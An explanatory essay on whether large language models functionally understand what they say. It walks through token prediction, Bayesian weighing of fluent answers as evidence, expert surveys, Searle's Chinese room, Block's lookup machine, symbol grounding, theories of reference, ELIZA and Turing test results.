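# Fluent Conversation, Understanding in Language Models, and the Case for Slowing Down

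## The question, and how a language model produces conversation

A large language model is a neural network, a program that learns from examples instead of following rules written by a person, and its basic skill is predicting the next piece of a text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models trained further to act as assistants. They can converse on almost any subject, and Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, note that they reliably pass short Turing tests, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with an unseen partner and guesses whether it is human. But researchers who know the technology well disagree about whether such systems understand what they write.

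Suppose someone asks a chatbot why most coasts have two high tides a day when there is only one Moon. It replies that the Moon pulls hardest on the water nearest to it and least on the water on the far side of the Earth, so the ocean stretches into two bulges, and each coast passes through both as the Earth turns. The person then asks why high tide comes about fifty minutes later each day. The chatbot answers that the Moon has moved along its orbit, so the Earth has to turn a little further to catch up. A teacher would be satisfied with these answers from a pupil. The exchange shows that the system can produce a correct explanation and a second answer consistent with it. Whether it also shows that the system understands tides depends on how the system arrived at the answers and on what besides understanding could have produced them.

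### How the reply is made

Software first cuts the question into tokens, units from a fixed vocabulary, each of them a word or part of a word. The network then computes, for every token in that vocabulary, the probability that it comes next given all the tokens so far:

$$P(\text{token}_i \mid \text{token}_1, \text{token}_2, \ldots, \text{token}_{i-1})$$

In Millière and Buckner's example, the model might give "be" the highest probability after "To be or not to". The program picks a token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again on the longer text. A two-hundred-token explanation of the tides takes two hundred such rounds.

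Developers can have the program pick each token at random in proportion to its probability, so it sometimes picks one that isn't the most probable. A setting called temperature controls how likely it is to pick less probable tokens. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, therefore distinguishes the distribution a model has learned from any particular sample drawn from it. An unchanged model can answer the same question well one time and poorly the next, which is a reason not to conclude much from one transcript.

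The network turns each token into a list of numbers, and each layer revises these numbers based on the surrounding text. It does this mainly through a mechanism called attention, which updates one token's numbers with information from other tokens. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", attention can add information from "class" to the numbers for "it". How strongly one token influences another depends on the network's weights, and a large model has billions of them.

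Training sets the weights. In the first stage, pretraining, a program runs the model over a huge body of human text and code, often trillions of words from websites, books and articles. At each position, it compares the model's probabilities with the token that came next. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token, so a probability of 0.9 gives a penalty of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. An optimisation algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the penalty. Nobody enters facts about the Moon, but text about the Moon is part of what the model is trained to predict.

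Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions or hold a conversation. *Large language models have learned to use language* (Lupyan, 2025) says base models "make lousy conversationalists" and notes that the public took no interest in GPT-3 but was amazed by ChatGPT, a version of it with further training. That training has two main parts. Developers fine-tune the model on curated examples of questions with good answers, which teach it the format and manners of conversation. They also have people rank alternative answers and adjust the model towards the kind that raters prefer, usually the more helpful, honest and harmless ones. Lin stresses that this alters the same weights that hold the model's knowledge, so it is a mistake to picture a neutral core with a polite mask on top. The familiar "assistant voice" also comes partly from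 low temperature settings and from the long, cautious instructions that companies place before the user's text. The patience and warmth of the tide explanation are largely traits that the developers selected for.

Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that a model cannot be doing anything as sophisticated as reasoning because it is only predicting tokens. The inference ignores the later training and mistakes the objective that shaped a system for a full description of what the system does. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) argue that the training objective reveals little about *how* a network meets it. A low penalty is compatible with crude methods and with subtle ones, and one model may use both. They are responding to the deflationary view that a language model is a vastly larger version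 of a simple word-counting program, which predicts text only by tallying how often words like "dog" or "cat" follow "The best pet is a".

### What "understanding" can mean

Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026), in *Machine understanding*, recommend putting every question about understanding in the form "Does S understand T?", with the system S and the target T specified. S might be a trained model on its own, the model with web search, or the model together with the person who prompts it. The choice matters because tools can change how well a system performs. Lin cites a genomics system in which a language model could query public databases; it scored 0.83 on a test where models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. T matters too, because a system might understand English syntax but not grief. The meaning of "understand" also needs to be specified, because people use the word for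 several different things.

*Functional understanding* is a grasp of how things are connected that is good enough for applying what one knows, extending it to new cases and correcting it when it is wrong. It comes in degrees and does not require conscious experience. Someone with a functional understanding of the tides can work out what would happen if the Moon orbited the Earth in exactly one day, in the direction the Earth turns. The Moon would stay above one spot, the two tidal bulges it raises would stay in place, and the lunar tide would no longer rise and fall. Chen and colleagues credit the philosopher James Woodward with the idea that "seeing" how a system works means being able to answer what-if questions like this one.

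They also describe two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given number of seconds. LOOK-UP stores a table of measured falls. EQUATION computes $d = \tfrac{1}{2}gt^2$, which leaves out air resistance, so it scores 76% on a certain test while LOOK-UP scores 83%. Anyone who equates understanding with the test score has to rank LOOK-UP higher. But only EQUATION can produce an answer for a time that is missing from the table. EQUATION is functionally ahead, and the test score was only evidence about which program is ahead, which in this case was misleading.

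*Conscious understanding* includes a felt experience of grasping something. *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) gives the example of the word "tickle", which a model can use although it has never had the sensation. Philosophers disagree about whether understanding requires consciousness, and Chen and colleagues point out that there is no widely accepted account of subjective experience or of how to measure it.

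*Meaning something by one's words* is different again. When a station loudspeaker plays "The next train is late", the sentence has a meaning and may be true, but nobody thinks the loudspeaker meant anything by it. Part of the issue is grounding, the connection between words and the things outside language that they are about. A system trained only on text may seem to lack it. The best-known philosophical arguments against machine understanding mostly concern meaning or consciousness. One example is John Searle's Chinese room, in which a man answers Chinese messages by following a rulebook.

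The main subject here is functional understanding, about which experiments can provide direct evidence. It also matters most for Mitchell and Krakauer's practical question of how far to trust these systems to diagnose diseases or drive cars. Medical software may be safe even if it has no feelings about pneumonia, but it is unsafe if it can recite the textbook on pneumonia and cannot apply it to an unusual patient.

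Whether people understand a language model is a separate question from whether the model understands anything, and people arguing about slowing AI development can easily confuse the two. Engineers can account for every step a pocket calculator takes, though it understands nothing about arithmetic, and physicists understand gravity even though nobody can trace how their neurons make that possible. Developers of language models know the training procedure exactly and can read every weight, but Mitchell and Krakauer observe that even the researchers who build these models have limited intuitions about systems of such scale. Pausing until models are reliable is therefore different from pausing until people can explain them, since one condition could be met without the other.

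### How much a fluent answer is worth as evidence

An observation supports a hypothesis to the extent that the hypothesis makes it more probable than the alternative does. The likelihood ratio measures this:

$$\text{likelihood ratio} = \frac{P(\text{observation} \mid \text{the model understands})}{P(\text{observation} \mid \text{the model does not understand})}$$

A person can update a belief by converting it to odds, multiplying the odds by the likelihood ratio, and converting the result back to a probability. The numbers in this example are illustrative. Someone thinks it 30% likely that a model functionally understands the tides, which gives odds of 0.30 to 0.70, or about 0.43. The model then explains the tides fluently. If a model that understood them would do so with probability 0.96, and one that did not with probability 0.80, the likelihood ratio is 0.96/0.80, or 1.2. The odds rise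 to about 0.51, and the probability to about 34%.

Now suppose a model correctly answers an unfamiliar problem that would be hard to solve from memory, and that a model with understanding does this with probability 0.6 and one without it with probability 0.06. The ratio is 10, so the odds rise to 4.3 and the belief rises from 30% to about 81%. The harder test is much better, even though a model with understanding would fail it 40% of the time, because a model without understanding would rarely pass it.

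Further fluent explanations add little evidence, because whatever produced the first will very probably produce the others too. Ten explanations, each with a ratio of 1.2, would give a combined ratio of 6.2 and raise the belief from 30% to 73% only if each were independent evidence. A breakdown in fluency, however, would be informative. On the same illustrative numbers, failing to explain the tides has probability 0.04 with understanding and 0.20 without, so it would lower the belief from 30% to about 8%.

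The probability of fluency without understanding is put as high as 0.80 because of how language models are trained. Pretraining penalises a model less the closer its predictions come to what people actually wrote, and many people have written explanations of the tides. Assistant training then rewards answers that raters like, and clear, friendly explanations are likely to please them. A network that had captured how the tides work would do well in this training, but so would one that had absorbed an enormous stock of phrasings and the contexts they belong to, with nothing inside it that connected the Moon's position to the height of the water. Chen and colleagues invoke Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target, to argue that performance on a measure is poor evidence of understanding once developers have optimised a system for that measure.

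Mitchell and Krakauer describe a case in which this happened unnoticed. BERT, an early language model, came close to human scores on a test that asked which of two statements was consistent with a short argument. In one item, about whether felons should be allowed to vote, the choices were "Grand theft auto is a felony" and "Grand theft auto is not a felony". Researchers then found that the presence of certain words, such as "not", helped predict the right choice. When they rebuilt the test without those clues, BERT did roughly as well as random guessing. A near-human score on the original test had been likely whether or not BERT understood the arguments, and researchers could not have known this from the score alone.

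How strongly fluent conversation counts as evidence of understanding depends on what the alternative is. If the alternative were a table of stored conversations, a sensible reply to a new question would be very strong evidence against it. Millière and Buckner say that language models are not such tables. The models memorise some passages word for word, but they also produce text that appears nowhere in their training data. More sophisticated sceptics hold that models interpolate, succeeding on cases sufficiently similar to their training examples and becoming unreliable elsewhere. A model like that would still explain the tides well, because explanations of the tides are common in training data.

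The facts about training do not show that understanding is absent, either. Human language contains abstractions that whole cultures have worked out, and Lupyan and colleagues (2026), in *How important is language for human-like intelligence?*, argue that a sufficiently powerful learner exposed to it will acquire a compressed model of the world, including much of its causal structure. If they are right, training on text is likely to produce understanding, which would be a reason to start from a higher figure than 30%. But it would not make a fluent answer any more useful for distinguishing the two hypotheses.

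Researchers have begun to apply explicit updating to the related and harder question of consciousness. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) starts the language models of 2024, humans, chickens and ELIZA, a simple chatbot of the 1960s, at the same average probability of consciousness, one in six, and then updates on ratings of each system's characteristics. Because all four start equal, any difference in their final probabilities comes from the evidence. The result still depends heavily on how one interprets that evidence. In *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a hypothetical optimist and a hypothetical sceptic assess the same public findings about language models and reach probabilities of consciousness of 0.397 and 0.005, respectively. The sceptic thinks the models pass only those tests that training had, in effect, optimised them to pass.

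### What experts have thought

Specialists would also start from very different priors. In May and June 2022, months before ChatGPT appeared, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) surveyed researchers in natural language processing, the field that builds language technology, for *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*. Asked whether some model trained only on text, given enough data and computing power, "could understand natural language in some non-trivial sense", 51% agreed and 49% disagreed. Mitchell and Krakauer cite this result as a sign of how stark the division was, and give the number of respondents as 480. That many people completed the survey, but the published percentages cover only the 327 who had recently co-authored at least two papers at the field's main venues, about 5% of those eligible.

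The statement concerned what some model could do in principle, so respondents could agree with it without believing that GPT-3 understood English. Michael and colleagues also deliberately left "understand" undefined and told people to answer according to how they thought the field should use the word. Agreement rose to 67% for models that also learn from images or other data. Agreement with the original statement was 61% among researchers in the United States and 31% among those in Europe. Americans were heavily overrepresented, so the even split partly reflects who answered. Only 36% thought that text-only tests could measure understanding, so some respondents must have believed that a model could learn to understand from text even though text-only tests could not measure that understanding.

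For *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (2025), Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues surveyed 303 researchers from several fields between November 2024 and January 2025. Only 29% called current systems intelligent. Students and postdocs were much more likely to do so than senior researchers, about 77% of whom disagreed. When asked which abilities the systems lacked, 36% of respondents ticked language understanding, which Højer and colleagues interpret as a change since the even split of 2022. The evidence for that change is weak, because the questions and samples differ and respondents may leave a box unticked without believing that the systems have the ability. For example, 47% did not tick embodiment, although ChatGPT has no body.

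Both surveys predate the current models, and the debate has continued. *Language Models Model Language* (2025) reports that prominent linguists still fault language models for an inability to "understand" language, and responds that these critics are imposing the requirements of their own theories. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), a reply by linguists to commentators on their earlier work, goes further and argues that it is hard to maintain that frontier models do not understand language at all, even if they understand it differently from people. That claim is about language, and a system could master English without understanding a subject it discusses, such as the tides.

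Sceptics often argue from tasks that people manage and models fail. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) objects that a failure proves the absence of a capability only if capabilities are all-or-nothing, and that it makes no sense to count the failures and dismiss the successes. A failed logic puzzle, like a fluent paragraph, has a likelihood ratio, which depends partly on how often a system that did understand would fail in the same way.

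## Philosophical arguments about whether words can show understanding

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game, because he saw no clear way to define "machine" or "think". In the original party game, an interrogator exchanges written messages with a man and a woman and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead. Turing put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would guess wrong as often. Later writers usually simplify this to a judge trying to tell a machine from a human. Researchers have run that version, called the Turing test, with language models.

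Turing's imitation game rests on an argument from consistency. Nobody can inspect another person's mind, so people credit each other with thought based on what they say and do. A machine that conversed as well as a person would provide the same evidence, so people should credit it with thought too. Turing used this argument against the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who had said in 1949 that no machine equals a brain until it can write a sonnet "because of thoughts and emotions felt". Turing answered that, by this standard, nobody can be sure that anyone else feels anything either. He agreed that consciousness is mysterious but thought people could answer his question without solving the mystery.

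The weak point is the claim that the grounds are the same. A friend who explains the tides has a brain like her listener's and learned to speak in much the same way. She could have memorized the explanation, but she can't have done that for every subject the listener might raise. A language model has read trillions of words on nearly every subject, so the same explanation from a model is weaker evidence of understanding. Turing's answer to Jefferson holds up better, because he left open whether a machine is conscious and defended studying what machines can do without settling that first.

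### The Chinese room

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, argued against the claim that a computer with the right program literally understands, which he called "strong AI". He did not object to "weak AI", which treats computers as tools for studying the mind. His main example was a program from Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, is served a burned one, and storms out without paying. The program could answer that the man did not eat the hamburger, although the story never says so, because it had general information about restaurants.

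Searle then imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and rules in English for matching some shapes with others. The people outside call one batch the story, another the questions, and the rules the program. He follows the rules and hands back shapes, which they read as answers. In time his answers become as good as a native speaker's, yet he still has no idea that the story concerns a hamburger. His argument comes to this:

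1. The man runs the whole program, and his answers are as good as a native speaker's.
2. He understands no Chinese.
3. A computer running the program has nothing relevant to understanding that he lacks.
4. Therefore, running a program is not enough for understanding, however good the answers are.

The best-known objection, the systems reply, holds that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rulebook, the scratch paper and the stored symbols, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise all of it and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he would still understand no Chinese. If someone says that a Chinese-speaking subsystem has formed inside him, Searle replies that it knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle", while the part of him that speaks English knows that hamburgers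 are food.

The computer scientist John McCarthy objected to this answer in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980). He called the man Mr. Hyde and the process the man carries out in his head Dr. Jekyll. Everyone agrees that Hyde does not understand Chinese, McCarthy wrote, but Jekyll may, provided that certain other conditions for understanding are met. An ability can belong to a process and not to the person carrying it out. Someone could work through a chess program by hand as operations on numbers, without learning that the numbers stand for pieces. The procedure would play good chess even though the person did not know the rules. Searle accuses the systems reply of begging the question, but his own argument assumes that if the man does not understand Chinese, neither does any process he carries out. That assumption also needs support, and the example does not provide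 it.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* also lists the robot reply, a standard response that proposes putting the computer inside a robot with cameras and motors so that its symbols connect with things. Searle answers that the man in the room would only receive more symbols, without knowing that some came from a camera or that his own output moved an arm. This answer works against the view that wiring alone produces an inner grasp of meaning, but it is weaker against the view that meaning consists partly in a system's dealings with its surroundings, since the robot would have such dealings whether or not the man knew about them.

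If the argument succeeds, it shows that the room lacks *intentionality*, the property of being about something, and in Searle's later presentations that it also lacks consciousness. It gives no reason to expect the room to fail in practice, because Searle stipulates that the room answers as well as a native speaker. The room would therefore also say correctly what would happen to the tides if the Moon orbited the Earth in a day. Searle accepts that understanding comes in degrees, and that his own German is worse than his French, but he says that the computer's understanding is zero. He is talking about what the answers mean to the system that produces them, so his conclusion would not help a hospital judge the error rate of diagnostic software.

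People often support Searle's conclusion by arguing that a computer model of conversation is not conversation, just as a computer model of a storm leaves nobody wet. Denis (2026), in *Conversing with a Conversational Agent*, replies that some activities consist of operations on symbols. A computer that multiplies two numbers really does calculate, and a chess program makes real moves. Denis argues that conversation is also such an activity, because it consists of addressing someone, responding, and taking up what was said. A chatbot can object to a researcher's hypothesis and revise the objection when challenged, which a book cannot do. Denis does not infer that the chatbot understands. He also accepts that a person who asserts something can be held to it, while a chatbot's apology or promise need not commit anyone to anything. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) likewise treats whether a model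 understands as secondary to where meaning arises in its exchanges with people. It cites the philosopher O'Connor's conclusion that behaviour alone cannot settle whether models take part in our language games, Wittgenstein's term for the shared activities in which words have their use.

### Block's machine

Searle doesn't specify what is in the rulebook, but its contents matter a great deal for functional understanding. Someone following the rules might work out an answer from the facts of the story, or might only look up an answer that somebody else worked out. The philosopher Ned Block built an argument on the second possibility in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981).

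Block starts by revising the Turing test, because human judges may reject an intelligent machine for its odd style and are also easily fooled. The 1960s chatbot ELIZA, about two hundred lines of code in one version, looked for key words. If someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody", it might answer "What else comes to mind when you think of your father?" The secretary of its inventor, Joseph Weizenbaum, asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it privately. Block therefore removes the judge and considers a stricter definition of conversational intelligence, as the disposition to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks, including those that nobody actually makes.

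Then he describes a machine that meets even this definition. Its programmers write down every sensible conversation that could fit into, say, an hour. Each time the person types, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far and prints the next line of that conversation.

1. Within the time limit, the machine would respond sensibly to anything.
2. It only retrieves lines that its programmers wrote, so it has no intelligence of its own.
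3. Therefore, responding sensibly, even to every possible remark, is not enough for intelligence.

Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing that produces it, a doctrine he calls psychologism. He does not require the processing to be human, and says it would be "crude human chauvinism" to deny that Martians were intelligent because they thought by quite different mechanisms. By "intelligence" he means having thought or reason, so his argument bears on functional understanding much more directly than Searle's does. The machine does not grasp any connection between the Moon and the sea, even when its lines describe one well.

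The obvious reply is that nobody could build it. Suppose the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and a conversation lasts 500 tokens, about a page of text. The number of possible sequences is

$$(10^5)^{500} = 10^{2500}.$$

A language model with a trillion parameters, each stored in sixteen bits, holds

$$10^{12} \times 16 = 1.6 \times 10^{13} \text{ bits}.$$

Almost all of those sequences are gibberish, which Block's programmers would leave out, but the table would still be too large for the model to store. If only two tokens were acceptable at each step, there would be $2^{500}$, or about $3 \times 10^{150}$, conversations. Each token from this vocabulary takes about 17 bits to store, so a 500-token conversation takes about 8,500 bits. The model's whole memory would have room for fewer than two billion such conversations.

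So no language model is Block's machine. His conclusion about what intelligence is doesn't depend on whether the machine can be built, because he needs only a coherent example. But since it can't be built, a real system has to produce most of its replies from something more compact than a table.

However, a compact rule does not necessarily capture a deep regularity. The formula for a falling object covers every possible time in one line because it captures how distance depends on time. ELIZA, a tiny program, also covered an unlimited number of sentences, but it did so by reacting to words such as "father". BERT relied on words such as "not" in a similarly shallow way. Telling deep regularities from shallow ones in a modern model requires harder tests or examining its internal workings.

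### Grounding, the octopus and the parrot

In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad gave a different reason for doubt, the *symbol grounding problem* of how symbols can get their meaning from anything other than more symbols. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, illustrate it with someone who knows no Chinese and tries to learn it from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads only to more Chinese. Harnad argued that meaning requires some symbols to connect with perception or action, so a system of symbols alone has no meaning of its own. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) argues that language models inherit a variant of this problem, because statistical regularities in text shape what they write and they have no causal contact with what they describe.

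One reply is that "grounding" covers several relations, and a system can have some without others. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) takes up a distinction by the philosophers Coelho Mollo and Millière between referential, sensorimotor, relational, communicative and epistemic grounding. Referential grounding connects a model's states and outputs to things outside it. Relational grounding concerns how representations are arranged relative to one another. A model trained on text has no sensorimotor grounding, but text contains a lot of information about relations.

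Relations between words can also reveal more than the dictionary example suggests. *Meaning without reference in large language models* (Piantadosi and Hill, 2022) points to work in which researchers translated between languages by aligning the word representations of models for each language, without being told which words matched. This was possible because words relate to one another in similar ways in both languages. An English speaker with only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary might therefore decode it by matching its structure to that of English. But that reader already knows what the English words are about, and Harnad asks how the first language gets its connection to the world.

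Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, turned the worry into an argument about language models:

1. A system trained only on *form*, the marks or sounds of a language, meets only patterns among forms.
2. Meaning is a relation between forms and something outside language.
3. Patterns among forms do not reveal that relation.
4. Therefore, such a system has no way to learn meaning.

They illustrate it with a hyper-intelligent octopus. Two people on separate islands send messages through an underwater cable, and the octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns and eventually impersonates one of them. It handles small talk well, but in the version van Duijn and colleagues retell, the other islander asks for help fending off a bear, and the octopus fails because it has never had access to the things the words are about.

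Unlike Searle's argument, this one implies an observable failure, so it concerns functional understanding as well as meaning. Current chatbots give usable advice about bears, but this is only weak evidence against Bender and Koller, because the web contains plenty of such advice, whereas the octopus had overheard only two people's messages. That difference also weakens the claim that form could *never* be enough. If the amount and variety of text affect how well a learner can give advice about bears, only experiments can establish what text can teach.

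The octopus would do worse at picking out a coconut, and Piantadosi and Hill concede that knowing which words accompany "coconut" would not help it find one. Two lines of work suggest that the gap between words and things may be small for a learner that has absorbed enough text. In an experiment by Patel and Pavlick that van Duijn and colleagues describe, GPT-3 saw a few examples of direction words such as "left" and "north" in a grid world written out as text. It then applied other direction words correctly, even after the researchers rotated the world, but not after they scrambled which word went with which direction. This suggests that the model already had the relations between the words and needed only a few examples to connect them to the grid world. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) reports that a simple linear transformation can map a text model's representations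 of words onto a vision model's representations of the corresponding things. Such a match is good evidence of relational grounding, but it does not show that the text model could find the coconut alone, because the transformation connects it to a second system that has processed images.

Many current systems receive images, and some take actions. Van Duijn and colleagues note that an agent which deletes a file and then cannot open it receives feedback from the world on its use of the word "delete". This is a modern form of the robot reply, and it weakens the octopus argument's premise that the system is exposed only to form. They add that the feedback mostly reaches the model as more text and changes its weights only if developers later train on it. To their knowledge, nobody has tested whether acting in this way improves a model's representations.

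The phrase "stochastic parrot" comes from a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues on the risks of ever larger language models. "Stochastic" means governed by chance. They argue that a language model stitches together linguistic forms from its training data based on how likely they are to occur together, "without any reference to meaning". Their description includes a claim about meaning and a claim about mechanism. The arithmetic for Block's machine rules out a model that plays back whole conversations, but not one that recombines short fragments.

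Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, restates the scepticism more broadly, arguing that "artificial intelligence" has never named a coherent set of technologies. She classes language models with image and video generators as machines for producing synthetic media, and says that language models respond with "apparently coherent text". She also argues that researchers have treated large or varied benchmarks as measures of general ability, which led to unsupported claims of "natural language understanding". The BERT case supports her point about benchmarks. She is less convincing when she says that the diverse functions people attribute to AI belong to separate, purpose-built systems. That is true of a protein-folding program and a chess program, but a single language model translates, writes code and explains the tides. *Understanding Large Language Models* identifies this generality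 as what revolutionised the field.

### Two ways for words to get their meaning

The octopus argument assumes that meaning depends on reference, the link between a word and the thing it stands for. Piantadosi and Hill reject this assumption. The terms "justice" and "perpetual motion machine" are meaningful, although nobody could point to justice and a perpetual motion machine cannot exist. Even the meaning of "postage stamp" doesn't depend on the stamps people have seen. If a country issued stamps made of glass or larger than a house, people would still recognise them as stamps. Something is a stamp, roughly, if a person pays for it and attaches it to a letter to have the letter delivered. The word's meaning lies largely in its relations to "payment", "letter" and "delivery", so it didn't need a new definition when credit cards changed how people pay.

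Philosophers call this view *conceptual role theory*, and it makes learning meaning from text much less mysterious. Piantadosi and Hill compare it with working out a theory of gravity from the Moon's movements, which is possible because gravity produced those movements. Similarly, people's concepts produced the text, so a learner may be able to recover some of the concepts from it. They do not claim that it would recover them completely. The octopus lacks part of the role of "coconut", such as what coconuts look like, and they expect experience of acting and perceiving to enrich a model's concepts. But they see no sharp line between meaningless and meaningful, just as "water" meant something before anyone knew about H₂O.

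*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) objects that, even under conceptual role theory, a word's meaning depends on more than its relations to other words. Seeing a cat and saying "this is a cat" is part of the word's role, and so is acting on what someone says about a cat. A system that only relates words to other words would have part of that role, and how large a part depends on the topic. Most of what there is to understand about the tides is how the Moon's position, the Earth's rotation and the height of the water are related, but relations among words leave out much of what "tickle" means. Conceptual role theory therefore supports functional understanding of some subjects more strongly than of others, and it does not address consciousness.

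Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, by contrast, accept that meaning needs reference and argue that language models' words may refer. If ants crawling in the sand happen to trace the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", they have said nothing. But suppose Luke has just read that sentence in a short article, knows nothing else about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, and sends it as a text message. He has said something false about Peano, because the proof was Kurt Gödel's. Luke must therefore have referred to Peano, even though his only substantive belief about him fits Gödel instead.

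Unlike the ants, Luke belongs to a community whose use of the name leads back, speaker by speaker, to the man himself. The philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam developed this view, known as externalism. Putnam supported it by imagining a planet called Twin Earth, whose rivers contain a liquid that looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical composition. Before anyone knows chemistry, people on the two planets believe the same things about "water" and draw the same inferences, yet their words refer to different liquids because the words have different histories. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that if reference works this way, the text that goes into a language model consists of words with histories, not just bare form. Those histories can fix what the words refer to, whether or not the model has any access to them.

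They don't claim to have proved that models refer. The answer depends on whether a model belongs to the relevant speech community. They call that question tricky, though chatbots' ordinary use of language makes them look closer to Luke than to the ants. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) appeals to Kripke's own condition that someone who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person it came from. Luke can have that intention while knowing nothing about Peano, so his case does not show that reference is possible without intentions. The question is then whether models have any intentions. Piantadosi and Hill think that models probably plan implicitly, because their internal states represent the situation and shape what they write. A critic could accept that and still deny that planning a sentence amounts to intending to speak as others do.

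Even if Mandelkern and Linzen are right that a language model's words can refer, this would tell us little about functional understanding. Luke can talk about Peano while understanding almost nothing about him. Their thesis is also about the words, and they leave aside whether the model itself refers to anything. These are separate questions, since a station loudspeaker can play words that refer to a train without itself referring to the train.

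### "Only predicting the next token"

People often reduce the parrot view to the remark that a language model only predicts the next token. To show that the model lacks understanding, the argument must also assume that training on this task can teach only which tokens tend to occur together, and that knowing this is not understanding. The argument fails at the first assumption because, as Beckmann and Queloz argue, a training objective reveals little about how a network meets it.

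*Understanding Large Language Models* uses evolution to argue that simple objectives can produce complex behavior. Animals that had only to survive and reproduce came to defend territories and form social bonds. Piantadosi and Hill give the example of AlphaFold, a neural network trained to predict the shapes of single proteins. It was never shown a zinc ion, yet it often places the surrounding parts of a protein exactly as they would sit around one. Predicting shapes well apparently required it to learn some chemistry that its developers had not set out to teach it.

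These examples establish only a possibility. Evolution also produced bacteria, which reproduce successfully without forming friendships. Defenders of language models therefore cannot argue from the training objective either. Piantadosi and Hill accept this. They hold that a system's architecture, training data and objective do not determine what its states mean, and that the only way to find out is to examine how those states relate to one another.

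This reply does not answer another version of the argument. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* cites the philosopher Sambrotta, who argues that language models follow statistical patterns and not norms of inference. Someone who reasons treats a conclusion as one that the evidence *supports*, and accepts that she has made a mistake if it does not. On this view, a model could produce all the right inferences without being answerable to any standard. Sambrotta's claim is about what it is to reason or to mean something, and a model that reliably drew the right inferences in unfamiliar cases could still have the functional understanding that matters for trusting its answers.

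Recent authors still reach different conclusions about this debate. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) gives most weight to the sceptics. It cites Goddu and colleagues, who deny that current models have genuine beliefs or understanding, and Yildirim and Paul, who grant them only "instrumental knowledge", statistical connections that allow useful predictions. Van Duijn and colleagues find that neither "stochastic parrot" nor "full understander" fits the evidence, and they think the philosophical dispute is partly about words. In *Conversational Agents and the Understanding of Human Language*, Popescu-Belis (2026) suggests that models may understand language "in their own ways", depending on the criteria. He offers this as a reflection and does not argue for particular criteria. His main conclusion is that progress in language technology has not much deepened people's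 understanding of how human minds process language.

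## Turing tests and studies of how people judge chatbots

People who talk with a chatbot usually form a view of what the conversation proves, even though philosophers can dispute it. They did so even with ELIZA, a program whose workings anyone can follow.

### ELIZA and its users

Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published ELIZA in 1966. The program used a script that listed keywords and, for each one, the patterns to look for and the replies to build. The best-known script, DOCTOR, imitated a psychotherapist. If a user typed "It seems that you hate me", the sentence matched a pattern made up of "you", then some other words, then "me". ELIZA put the words in between into a prepared frame and replied, "What makes you think I hate you?" The rule worked on any words, so "You glorp me" would have produced "What makes you think I glorp you?"

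Other rules swapped pronouns, so that "my boyfriend made me come here" came back as "Your boyfriend made you come here". When a sentence contained no keyword, ELIZA could print a stock phrase such as "Please go on" or return to something the user had typed earlier. In the sample conversation that Weizenbaum published, the user answers "Bullies" to a question about what else she associates with her father. ELIZA's next question is whether that has anything to do with her boyfriend making her come here. The program produced this question because her answer contained no keyword, though it looks like the most perceptive question in the conversation.

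Weizenbaum had ELIZA imitate a therapist because a therapist can appear to know almost nothing without seeming ignorant. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist replies "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes he has some reason for asking, not that he has never heard of boats. ELIZA's users made the same assumption, and so they credited the program with a purpose and knowledge it lacked.

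The strength of the reaction surprised Weizenbaum. Peters (2026), in *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?*, quotes his 1976 verdict that users who credited ELIZA with understanding showed "powerful delusional thinking". Later writers named the tendency to see humanlike qualities in such a simple system the *ELIZA effect*. The effect matters for modern chatbots because it shows that people can feel understood by a program that understands nothing they say.

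### Three-party tests with modern models

A judge in a Turing test is trying to detect the machine, which ELIZA's users were not, so the test better shows how well a machine can imitate a person when someone is suspicious. Many recent versions pair a judge with a single partner. In one such test, judges took GPT-4 for a human 54% of the time and GPT-4o 77% of the time. But a judge in that design can call every partner human. In Turing's three-party design, the judge has to choose between a person and a machine. When researchers tried it with older language models, judges identified the machine more than 90% of the time.

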